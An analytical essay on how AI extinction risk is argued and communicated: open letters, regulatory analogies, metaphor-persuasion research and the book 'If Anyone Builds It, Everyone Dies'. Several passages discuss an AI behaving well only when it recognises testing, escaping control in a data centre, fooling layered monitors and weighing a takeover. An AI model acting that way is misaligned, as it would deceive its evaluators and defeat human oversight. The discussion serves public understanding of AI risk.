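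At that point, however, the arithmetic becomes suspect. In an example from 2007 that Yudkowsky called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. However small a probability you give to the threat, the stranger can name enough victims to make the expected loss greater than five dollars. Nearly everyone agrees that you should keep the money, which means refusing to act on a tiny, made-up probability multiplied by a vast number. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say exactly why that is right.

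Expected loss is also a poor guide to action. A law that cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation. But if the law drove AI development to less careful companies and raised the risk to 1.1%, it would cause eight million more deaths in expectation. Someone who can't tell which would happen has no reason to support the law, however large the stakes. Much opposition to AI safety proposals is based on this kind of uncertainty, and the research on probability weighting is irrelevant to it.

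### Who says it is unlikely?

Many of the people who warn most loudly about AI deny that the probability of catastrophe is small. Yudkowsky has long objected when others describe the case as a tiny chance of an enormous loss, which he considers a bad reason to do anything. He thinks people have failed to notice that the risk is far higher than 1%, so they need an argument about how AI works rather than help with reasoning about small probabilities.

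Prospect theory also implies that people who overweight a 1% chance of loss will underweight a 95% chance, treating it as about 85%. In choices where the chance of losing was at least half, Tversky and Kahneman's students gambled 87% of the time, risking a larger loss rather than accepting a smaller one for certain. Stopping the development of advanced AI would mean giving up money and medical progress for certain, while even a very probable catastrophe leaves some chance of losing nothing. The students' options were roughly equal in value, which an indefinite ban and the death of everyone are not. But if the pattern carries over, some people could believe Yudkowsky's estimate and still prefer to risk the catastrophe.

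## The 2023 statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war

People who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is can still agree that governments should try to prevent one. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, sought that kind of agreement on May 30, 2023, when it published a signed 22-word statement that didn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe or propose any law: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

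Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, also signed. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not. The list of signatories in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes Bill Gates, a sitting US congressman, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and several researchers at Chinese institutions.

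### Asking for agreement instead of a pause

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had called for much more. It proposed a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It listed propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" among the dangers, but didn't use the word "extinction".

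To show that society can stop a dangerous technology, the letter compared AI with human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. These cases show that restraint is possible, but few companies were making money from any of them, while ChatGPT already had about 100 million users.

A detailed request gives each reader more to object to. Altman complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He then signed a 22-word statement that had hardly more nuance, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the pause, had to clarify the letter within days. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the letter did not ask for a ban on all AI research or on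 products already in use.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's executive director, told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". He hoped to unite experts who disagreed about what might go wrong and what to do about it. Mecklin (2023), writing in the Columbia Journalism Review, gave the same explanation for the statement's brevity. However, a lawmaker who agrees with the whole statement still can't tell from it how to vote. One signer might want a worldwide ban while another might want more research at their own company.

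Hendrycks also wanted the statement to let worried researchers see one another's names. He thought that even people in AI believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many of their colleagues privately shared the worry. This is pluralistic ignorance, the same effect that may have kept the students sitting in the smoke. The statement may have had a better chance of correcting it than the climate study that told people what percentage of their compatriots agreed with them. A computer scientist who hears that Hinton is worried learns more than someone who hears a poll result about strangers. No one seems to have tested this.

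The NonZero Newsletter suggested a less flattering explanation for the wording. Perhaps the signers decided to "turn up the volume" because the pause letter had mentioned ordinary harms such as propaganda and lost jobs and had led to little political action.

### What the comparison carries over

Hendrycks came closest to explaining the choice of pandemics and nuclear war in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He said that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before Covid, and that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI would not catch people off guard in the same way. He cited nuclear war as a danger that countries had reduced by cooperating. The press release's headline went further than the statement and put the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement ranks priorities, so someone can sign it while thinking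 nuclear war is much more likely than extinction from AI.

The most obvious similarity is scale. A bad enough pandemic or nuclear war could kill a large share of humanity, including people in countries that had nothing to do with starting it. The comparison also suggests that governments need to act, because individuals can't opt out of a pandemic, and a country's own precautions give it little protection if its neighbours are reckless. If the researchers' argument is right, an AI company's precautions likewise give it little protection if other companies are reckless. The comparison also makes it respectable to prepare for something that may never happen, since few people dismiss epidemiologists for preparing for pandemics.

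Three things that make pandemics and nuclear war easier to take seriously do not carry over:

- **A known mechanism.** Doctors can describe how a virus gets from one person to another, and physicists can calculate what a warhead does to a city. The statement doesn't mention how AI would kill anyone, and Roose noted that researchers sometimes stop short of explaining it.
- **Past cases.** The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, and two Japanese cities show what nuclear weapons do. No AI system has caused a disaster of remotely this kind.
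- **An agreed probability.** Historians and health officials can at least count past pandemics. Estimates for AI rest on judgment and vary enormously.

Nuclear war is only partly better understood than AI risk, since it has no agreed probability either. In a forecasting exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and about a 2% chance that AI would. For extinction the order was reversed, with 0.07% for nuclear weapons and 0.38% for AI. So even a group that doubted most of the specialists' warnings thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to kill everyone. This supports the statement's ranking of AI alongside nuclear war rather well, though the forecasters had no more of a track record on extinction than anyone else.

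"Global priority" may also mean less than it seems to, because a government could treat AI exactly as it treats pandemics and still do very little. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2020 that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ warfare, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning research team, rejected the comparison. In *Existential Risk?*, written the following week, he said he respected many of the signers but found their arguments vague. He wrote that he couldn't prove AI won't wipe people out, but he also couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead hostile aliens to us. He had also argued that AI would help people deal with the next pandemic, and so should be developed faster. AI does differ from nuclear war in this respect, because slowing AI down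 could delay a vaccine, while nuclear war has no benefits to weigh against its danger. This difference doesn't answer the argument that people could lose control of AI, but it is a reason to want that argument spelled out before taking precautions.

### What followed, and what the statement caused

According to *AI #14*, a sympathetic newsletter's account of the week, no one laughed when a reporter raised the new statement in the White House press room. People there had laughed in March at a question about everyone on Earth dying.

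Governments took up AI safety in the months after the statement. Britain announced on June 7 that it would host a summit on the subject. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech the next month. On October 30 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. That week 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed at Bletchley Park in England that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

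Much of this was under way before the statement. In April, Britain had promised £100 million for an AI taskforce. Biden and Vice President Harris had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in early May, and Altman had testified to the Senate soon afterwards. The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021. ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, would probably have led to hearings and summits even without the statement.

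The quotations are better evidence of the statement's influence than the dates. Two heads of government institutions quoted it when they wanted to mention extinction in public. One signer wrote in a later comment on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Center's announcement, that the statement had made AI extinction a subject people could discuss seriously, and that almost all of the signer's talks to officials and business leaders included a slide of it. Campaigners have also shown the list of names to lawmakers in private meetings. This suggests that the statement changed what people in authority could say without embarrassment. It is much harder to tell whether it changed any law, and official interest did not last everywhere. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and at a summit in Paris the next month Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities,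 not its safety.

The pause letter is easier to judge by its own goal, because it asked for something observable. No leading lab paused. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter made headlines and started a debate but had no effect on the industry's pace.

The public seems to have paid little lasting attention to either the pause letter or the statement. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the release of both texts and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which favours campaigning on everyday harms, and the findings support that approach. Searches are also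 a crude measure. People who read the 22-word statement in a newspaper had little more to look up, and trend charts usually show interest relative to a peak rather than the number of people searching. Still, serious public alarm would probably have produced some increase in searches. YouGov's polls also suggest that the public was not increasingly alarmed, since fewer Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race in late 2024 than in 2023.

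### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics thought both texts did damage by drawing attention away from harms that AI was already doing, such as biased decisions about jobs and policing. The pause letter's first citation was a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Bender, Gebru and their listed co-authors soon published a statement objecting to the letter's focus on hypothetical minds. In June 2023 *Nature* argued in an editorial that people should stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today.

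Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans beforehand. Different groups read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society, or described its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

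This is strong evidence against the claim that readers have a fixed capacity for worry about AI and direct it at whichever danger they read about last. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because ministers have limited time, whereas survey respondents can be concerned about every danger at once. Before the Bletchley summit, more than a hundred organisations, including Britain's main trade union federation, complained to Sunak that the agenda had left out workers and communities whom AI already affected. But Biden's order, signed the same week, covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as biological weapons. Governments can apparently address both current harms and catastrophic risks if they want to, though nobody has measured how often attention to one displaces attention to the other.

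### Were the company heads advertising?

Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* objected that such warnings are hype, as Seymour later did in Jacobin. Altman also favoured licensing the largest models, and an established company could obtain a licence more easily than a new rival.

The usual reply is that most of the prominent scientists who signed had no AI company to promote. García Martínez adds in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to warn the public. This is a good defense of the scientists but a weaker one of the executives, whose signatures committed them to nothing. Very few people at the leading labs had signed the pause letter, which would have delayed their work by six months.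 In June 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman publicly called for regulation.

Self-interest would explain this behaviour, but so would a sincere belief that the danger exists and that stopping alone would only let someone less careful take the lead. The executives' signatures are therefore little evidence of how large the risk is. Without them, the list would still include Hinton, Bengio and most of the other scientists. Some people who take the danger seriously now share the suspicion of self-interest. Max Tegmark and Nate Soares both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using safety as branding.

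### A short statement that asks for a ban

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute tried to combine brevity with a demand in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. A short preamble lists the reasons, from people becoming economically obsolete to extinction.

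Its early supporters were more varied than those of 2023. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), names Hinton and Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement but did not sign this one.

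Even this short text left room for disagreement about its meaning. Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, wrote about it under the title *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Under Russell's reading, a company might continue if it could show that its system was safe, but the text forbids development until scientists in general agree and the public approves. The text doesn't specify who would judge either condition, or how a country that accepted the prohibition could check on one that had not.

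The institute released a poll at the same time. According to Fortune (2025), 64% of US adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark inferred from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because a person can want strict rules and still want America to develop superintelligence first.

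The Center for AI Safety has since moved towards asking for action too. It has promised to give lawmakers in Washington and Brussels the signatures for Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 campaign led by popular video creators. The campaign's statement calls for a global slowdown through international agreements.

The Statement on Superintelligence had more than 15,000 signatures on its first day and almost 65,000 by that month's Future of Life Institute newsletter. Several thousand came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The latest total on the institute's website is 134,015, about four times the pause letter's 31,810. The site already showed that number in March 2026, so the counter may be out of date.

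## Bridges, medicines and nuclear agencies as models for AI rules

The 2023 statement used pandemics and nuclear war to convey how large the danger might be, but left open what to do about it. Lawmakers have to decide that, so most comparisons they hear are arguments for a particular kind of rule. People who want strict rules tend to compare AI with medicines or nuclear power, while those who want light rules tend to compare it with electricity or the early internet.

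### "Show that it is safe first"

The usual argument for strict rules goes like this:

1. Advanced AI resembles other industries whose products can kill people.
2. Companies in those industries must show that a product is safe before the public is exposed to it.
3. AI companies should have to do the same.

Part of the argument's appeal is that it seems to require nothing new. It also shifts the burden of proof from AI's critics to its makers, who have to show that it won't cause a disaster.

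The claim that other industries must prove their products safe first is true of bridges, medicines and airliners, but not of everything dangerous. American carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards, and most dietary supplements go on sale without anyone's approval. Where governments do require proof first, they usually began after people had died. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. An opponent of strict AI rules can fairly argue that governments should likewise wait to see what goes wrong with AI. The reply is that the country survived the poisoned medicine and could change its laws afterward, which would be impossible after human extinction.

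Companies must test every new medicine because nobody can tell in advance which ones would kill people, though most would not. The argument for treating AI like these industries likewise needs only a plausible chance of severe harm, which many sceptics would grant, so it does not assume the danger that is in dispute. It is harder to say what "showing that it is safe" would mean for AI, and the three industries show safety in different ways.

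An engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will hold. An ordinary structural steel hanger with a cross-section of 100 square centimetres begins to stretch permanently under about 250 tonnes. If the heaviest load it should ever carry is 100 tonnes, it has a safety factor of 2.5, and any other engineer can check the calculation. Such calculations sometimes leave something out. In 1940, wind twisted the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State until it fell, four months after it opened. Its designers had treated wind as a steady push. But they understood most of the physics, and engineers soon learned the rest by testing models in wind tunnels.

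Engineers can calculate whether a bridge is safe, but no equivalent calculation exists for a superintelligence, because researchers can't yet reliably measure what a system aims at or predict what it would do in untested situations. A law that held superintelligence to the same standard would therefore in effect ban it until they could. Some campaigners want such a ban, but a legislator could mistake the law for one that only adds paperwork.

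Medicines are a closer match for AI than bridges are, because nobody can calculate from a molecule what it will do to a patient. Regulators instead accept evidence from trials, which begin with a few dozen volunteers and often end with thousands. If a drug caused a deadly reaction in one patient in 1,000, the chance that 3,000 people would all take it without such a reaction is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A trial of that size with no such deaths is therefore good evidence that the true rate is lower.

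This reasoning depends on the drug acting in later patients much as it did in the trial. An AI, unlike a drug, might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. The rule for medicines also applies mainly at the point of sale, which may be too late. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law, notes in *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of AI metaphors, that treating AI as a product has this problem, because product-safety rules can miss risks that arise during development. A system capable of escaping its developers' control might do so in their data centre, before they had applied to sell it. The rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs would be a better model for that risk.

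Regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so manufacturers estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of individual systems. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and either can keep the plane flying, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion. That holds only if the failures are independent. On Boeing's 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could make software push the nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. AI developers also hope to rely on several layers of protection, such as using one AI to monitor another. If both AIs share a flaw, or if a clever enough system can fool every layer, multiplying the probabilities badly understates the risk.

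The argument is reasonable about who should have to produce the evidence, but it doesn't establish what evidence a regulator should accept. Nobody yet knows what to accept for the systems that worry people most.

### Choosing an agency

Comparisons also influence which institution people propose. Maas points out that anyone who calls for an AI version of an existing body is implicitly comparing AI to whatever that body deals with. That comparison affects which of AI's problems seem to need international action, and whether action seems feasible.

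| Model | What it does | When it would suit AI |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspects nuclear sites and keeps track of nuclear material | If dangerous AI needs something scarce that inspectors can count |
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Runs shared machines and publishes the results | If the main problem is that rivals rush, or can't afford the research alone |
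| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Summarises published research for governments | If governments mainly lack agreed facts |
| Arms-control treaties | Limit or ban particular weapons | If each side prefers a shared limit to a race and can catch cheating |

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA can do its job because a bomb needs particular materials. Its inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, a figure that has hardly changed in decades. The closest equivalent in AI is the specialised chips that developers use to train large models. Chips are countable and big data centres are hard to hide, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, so any fixed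 limit would go out of date. Maas gives a precedent from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above set thresholds that made far too little allowance for how fast the technology was changing.

The IAEA's record is also mixed. Iraq worked secretly on a bomb in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty requiring it to accept inspections, and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Inspectors can report a suspected violation, but other governments have to act on it.

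A CERN for AI would rest on nearly the opposite view of the danger. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to do physics that none of them could easily afford alone, and nobody seriously expected its machines to be dangerous. A joint AI laboratory might end a race among its members, but if building a superintelligence at all is the danger, building it together would not remove that danger. CERN also has no power to stop anybody else from building an accelerator.

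The IPCC, the most modest of these models, does no research of its own, recommends no particular policy, and publishes its full assessments five to eight years apart. At that pace, a report on AI could be describing systems several generations old. The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI that is meant to report every year. Such a panel can settle what researchers know, but it can't do much about disagreements that come from judgment, as most disagreements about extinction do.

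People who think that rivals must restrain each other use arms control as their model. Its success has depended a good deal on verification. American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos, and the two countries mostly kept to their limits. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it in 1972. AI falls somewhere between the two, since satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its computers are doing.

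### Comparisons that favour light rules

Andrew Ng has called AI "the new electricity". Electricity is useful for almost everything, and a regulator who demanded proof that it was safe in general would have delayed refrigerators and X-ray machines as well as the electric chair. People who see AI this way will want separate rules for medical AI, AI in cars and so on, much as Michael Lind does. But the history of electricity gives opponents of regulation less support than it seems to, because governments set wiring standards and control what many grid companies may charge. Electric current also has no aims, and engineers understood it well when they wired the cities.

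The early internet is a better example for supporters of light rules. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and the following year the Clinton administration said that the private sector should lead. An enormous industry grew, and when problems appeared, a government could amend a bad law or prosecute a fraudulent company afterwards. AI has largely been like this so far. But the internet never threatened human survival, so its history is not evidence that people could correct AI's first really serious failure.

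Comparing AI development to a race has probably had more influence in Washington than either of these. The White House named its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. In a race, the prize goes to whoever finishes first, so any rule that slows your own side helps the rival. This argument is sound if the winner can control what it has built, but otherwise the country that comes second may be no worse off than the one that comes first. Someone who thinks control will be easy has good reason to fear falling behind, so the disagreement about racing is mostly a disagreement about how hard AI will be to control.

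Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can evidently support either a race to build it or a treaty to limit it, depending on which part of the Cold War the speaker has in mind. Maas lists nuclear weapons as a comparison that draws attention to races between states and to the spread of the technology, but they are also what the IAEA and the arms treaties deal with. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build missiles and then, in 1972, agreed to limit them.

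### When a metaphor reaches the law

The review by the Institute for Law & AI collects 55 ways of describing AI, only a few of which are about outright catastrophe. It groups them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick), how it works (autocomplete, an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a slave, a mirror, a child), what people use it for (a judge, a weapon) or its side effects (a pollutant). Each description draws attention to some problems and away from others. For example, someone who thinks of AI as a black box will worry about explaining its decisions, and may forget that people chose what to build.

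Maas's legal cases show how much can depend on a comparison:

- In the mid-2000s American courts, hearing disputes over censorship by search engines, tended to treat a page of results like a newspaper's editorial.
- Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, with very different consequences for whether the weapons are legal.
- A chatbot that resembles a search engine may get some protection from Section 230. If a court decides that it creates its own content, the company could be liable for every falsehood.
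- Artists suing the makers of image generators called them "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders replied that training is more like an art inspector taking measurements, which would suggest that it infringes nothing.

Maas also describes how the US military came to treat "cyberspace" as a domain of war like land or sea, which strengthened the case for a separate Cyber Command. It is hard to know how much the word contributed, because generals who wanted a new command had good reason to favour language that made one seem natural. The court cases are better evidence that analogies influence decisions, since judges often have to decide which existing category a new thing belongs to, and they do it by analogy.

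Vivid language doesn't always work. Campaigners helped win bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines by stressing the terrible injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach has been less successful against "killer robots".

### Beasts, viruses and crime

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change someone's opinion about policy comes from experiments on crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and the others read that it was a "virus infecting" it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of the students who had read about a beast suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The rest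 preferred reforms such as better schools. Only 3% named the metaphor as the part of the report that influenced them most.

In a second experiment the reports differed by one word, "beast" or "virus", and the figures were 71% and 54%. The effect disappeared when people only thought of a synonym for the word before reading a report without it. In another version, the metaphor influenced what people chose to investigate further if it came at the start of the report, but not if it came at the end. A later paper by the same researchers, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported an effect even on people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read.

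Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) then failed to find this effect in the four experiments of *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, one in Dutch and three in English. They added a version that simply called crime a "problem", and scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many of their two favourite measures involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem, so the metaphor made no detectable difference. In the two experiments that asked for people's views before and after reading, reading about crime moved them towards enforcement whichever version they saw.

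Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch schemes, had changed its meaning. People had rated it as slightly closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform in 2014. After the researchers reclassified it, both the rival team's largest experiment and their own new one showed a difference of about five percentage points in the predicted direction. Reclassifying a measure deserves some suspicion when it makes the results fit a theory, although they had collected new ratings to justify it. They also ran a cleaner test with 521 people and only two options, police patrols and school reform. Of those who read about a beast, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read about a virus.

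That is less than half the original gap, and only just statistically significant. The 2011 paper claimed that a metaphor could matter more than the difference between Democrats and Republicans, but in the two-option test the parties differed by 22 points and the metaphors by less than eight. Christmann and Göhring (2016) considered their small German study, *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, a successful replication, but the result was no longer significant when they analysed it exactly as the original researchers had.

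Reviews that combine many experiments also find small effects. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor a Meta-Analysis* put the average correlation between using a metaphor and changing attitudes at 0.07. In an evenly split audience, that would mean roughly 53.5% agreement among people who heard the metaphor and 46.5% among those who heard plain language. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) looked only at politics and also found that metaphors helped. In the first review, the correlation rose to 0.42 under the best conditions, with a single new metaphor, early in the message, about a subject the audience already knew. People who warn about superintelligence can meet most of these conditions but not the last, because they need a comparison to explain a subject their audience doesn't know.

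### What people make of AI metaphors

When Americans are asked what AI is like, they seldom name something frightening. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) draws on surveys in which Americans completed the sentence "AI is like…" between May 2023 and August 2024. The researchers sorted 11,790 usable answers with software and then by hand, and found 20 common themes. Tools and brains were the most common, at about 10% each, followed by search engines, assistants and robots. Thieves made up 0.5%. Over the period, the share of answers that made AI sound human rose by 34%, and a measure of the answers' warmth rose by 41%. The question was about how AI works, so it didn't particularly invite people to mention danger.

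The metaphors helped predict how much people trusted AI. Age, sex, race and use of AI explained 12% of the differences in trust, and adding the metaphors, with their warmth, competence and human-likeness, raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a god trusted it more than others did, which is a reason to doubt that "god-like AI" works as a warning. Cheng and colleagues say their data can't show cause. Someone may trust AI because they think of it as a friend, or call it a friend because they already trust it.

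Many critics object to describing AI as if it were a person. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that such descriptions influence the roles we allow AI to have in society. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to test whether this language changes people's views of AI. They analysed answers from 815 Americans who had each read several pages about AI. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Similar pairs of texts described the systems that recommend films and products. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about loss of control, jobs, safety testing, AI's effect on society and who is to blame when AI does harm.

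The human-like wording made almost no difference. The evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. Hou and colleagues caution that a small effect could still exist, or build up over years of reading such language. The result suggests that writing that an AI "wants" to avoid shutdown is unlikely to immediately persuade or put off many readers, so people explaining AI risk can choose their wording mainly for accuracy.

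A separate group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, including a passage saying that its capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for that change was overwhelming. They also seemed less confident in safety testing, but some of that shift may have come from differences between the questions asked before and after. The result on loss of control, the outcome closest to the extinction argument, was inconclusive. The articles also made many other arguments, so the results don't show how much the nuclear comparison contributed.

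That is the nearest thing to a test of the extinction analogies, since no published experiment appears to have tested them directly. Researchers could easily do so by giving people the same short account of AI risk, telling some that AI is like a new medicine, others that it is like electricity and the rest neither, and then asking what rules they want. To learn whether an analogy helps people understand, they would also have to ask readers to explain the argument in their own words, and none of the crime experiments did anything like that.

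## A book of parables and a dated scenario

In 2025 two groups of writers tried to help people imagine the danger from AI, at much greater length than a single comparison allows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on September 16. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and they make much of their case through parables and historical comparisons. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published five months earlier, mostly avoids comparisons and instead tells a month-by-month story in which a company builds AI that it can't control.

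### Birds that count stones

One of the book's parables concerns the Correct-Nest aliens, intelligent, bird-like creatures who care intensely about how many stones lie in a nest. They consider two, three, five, seven and eleven correct, but not nine. The correct numbers are all prime, but the aliens don't think of them that way. *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (Johnson, 2026) explains that a correct number feels right to them, as two plus two making four does to us, and that they see a wrong one as a moral tragedy.

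The parable helps answer the objection that anything so intelligent would know better than to kill everyone. A human visitor could learn the aliens' rule in a minute and predict which nests they would admire without caring whether a nest held seven stones or nine, because understanding a value doesn't require sharing it. Johnson takes the aliens to stand for an AI that pursues some equally odd value with great competence. The story also works if the aliens stand for people, who are sure that any clever visitor must see why human lives matter.

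A capable mind could therefore have values that seem bizarre to us. The parable gives no reason to think that training would produce such a mind, since nobody trained the aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on a comparison with evolution to make that argument. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sugar and fat because it helped them survive. Their descendants invented ice cream, which satisfies the taste but does little for survival. Training an AI to score well might likewise leave it with tastes that match its developers' wishes only until it has other options.

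The philosopher William MacAskill, whose short review Johnson quotes, objects to this much as critics object to the gorilla comparison. He argues that AI developers, unlike evolution, can inspect what they are making and correct it. He also argues that an AI with somewhat wrong values need not try to overthrow anyone. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, an AI that disliked risk might prefer a modest share of the world's resources, guaranteed by people, to a gamble on getting everything. Its choice would depend on its chance of winning, which would presumably rise as it became more capable.

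### A stick that kills

The book's closest parallel to Yudkowsky's comparison in TIME, the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first, comes from the Spanish conquest of Mexico. An Aztec warrior who had never seen a gun would hardly have guessed that the strangers carried a stick they could point at a man to kill him. Lawfare quotes another version from the book, in which a cavalry regiment of 1825 faces a modern military.

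Unlike the commander in 1066, the Aztecs really did face more advanced technology, so we can check what happened. Years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that the conquistadors won although their technology was not hugely better, they had a minuscule share of the world's resources, and they knew very little about the places they were invading. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. He is in one respect a better precedent for AI than an army from 2023, because he, like an AI, had to rely on other people's resources. He won allies by diplomacy, and tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies did much of his fighting.

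In other respects the history fits the book's lesson badly. The guns didn't stay mysterious for long. According to *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, the Aztecs learned about Spanish weapons and tactics fairly quickly, though only by losing battles, and they never quite mastered pikes, which might have helped them most against cavalry. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its people, and many historians think disease contributed more to the conquest than weapons or cunning did. Other invasions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with much the same equipment, and four of them survived. Kokotajlo claimed only that a small force can occasionally conquer a much larger society, and these cases don't support much more than that.

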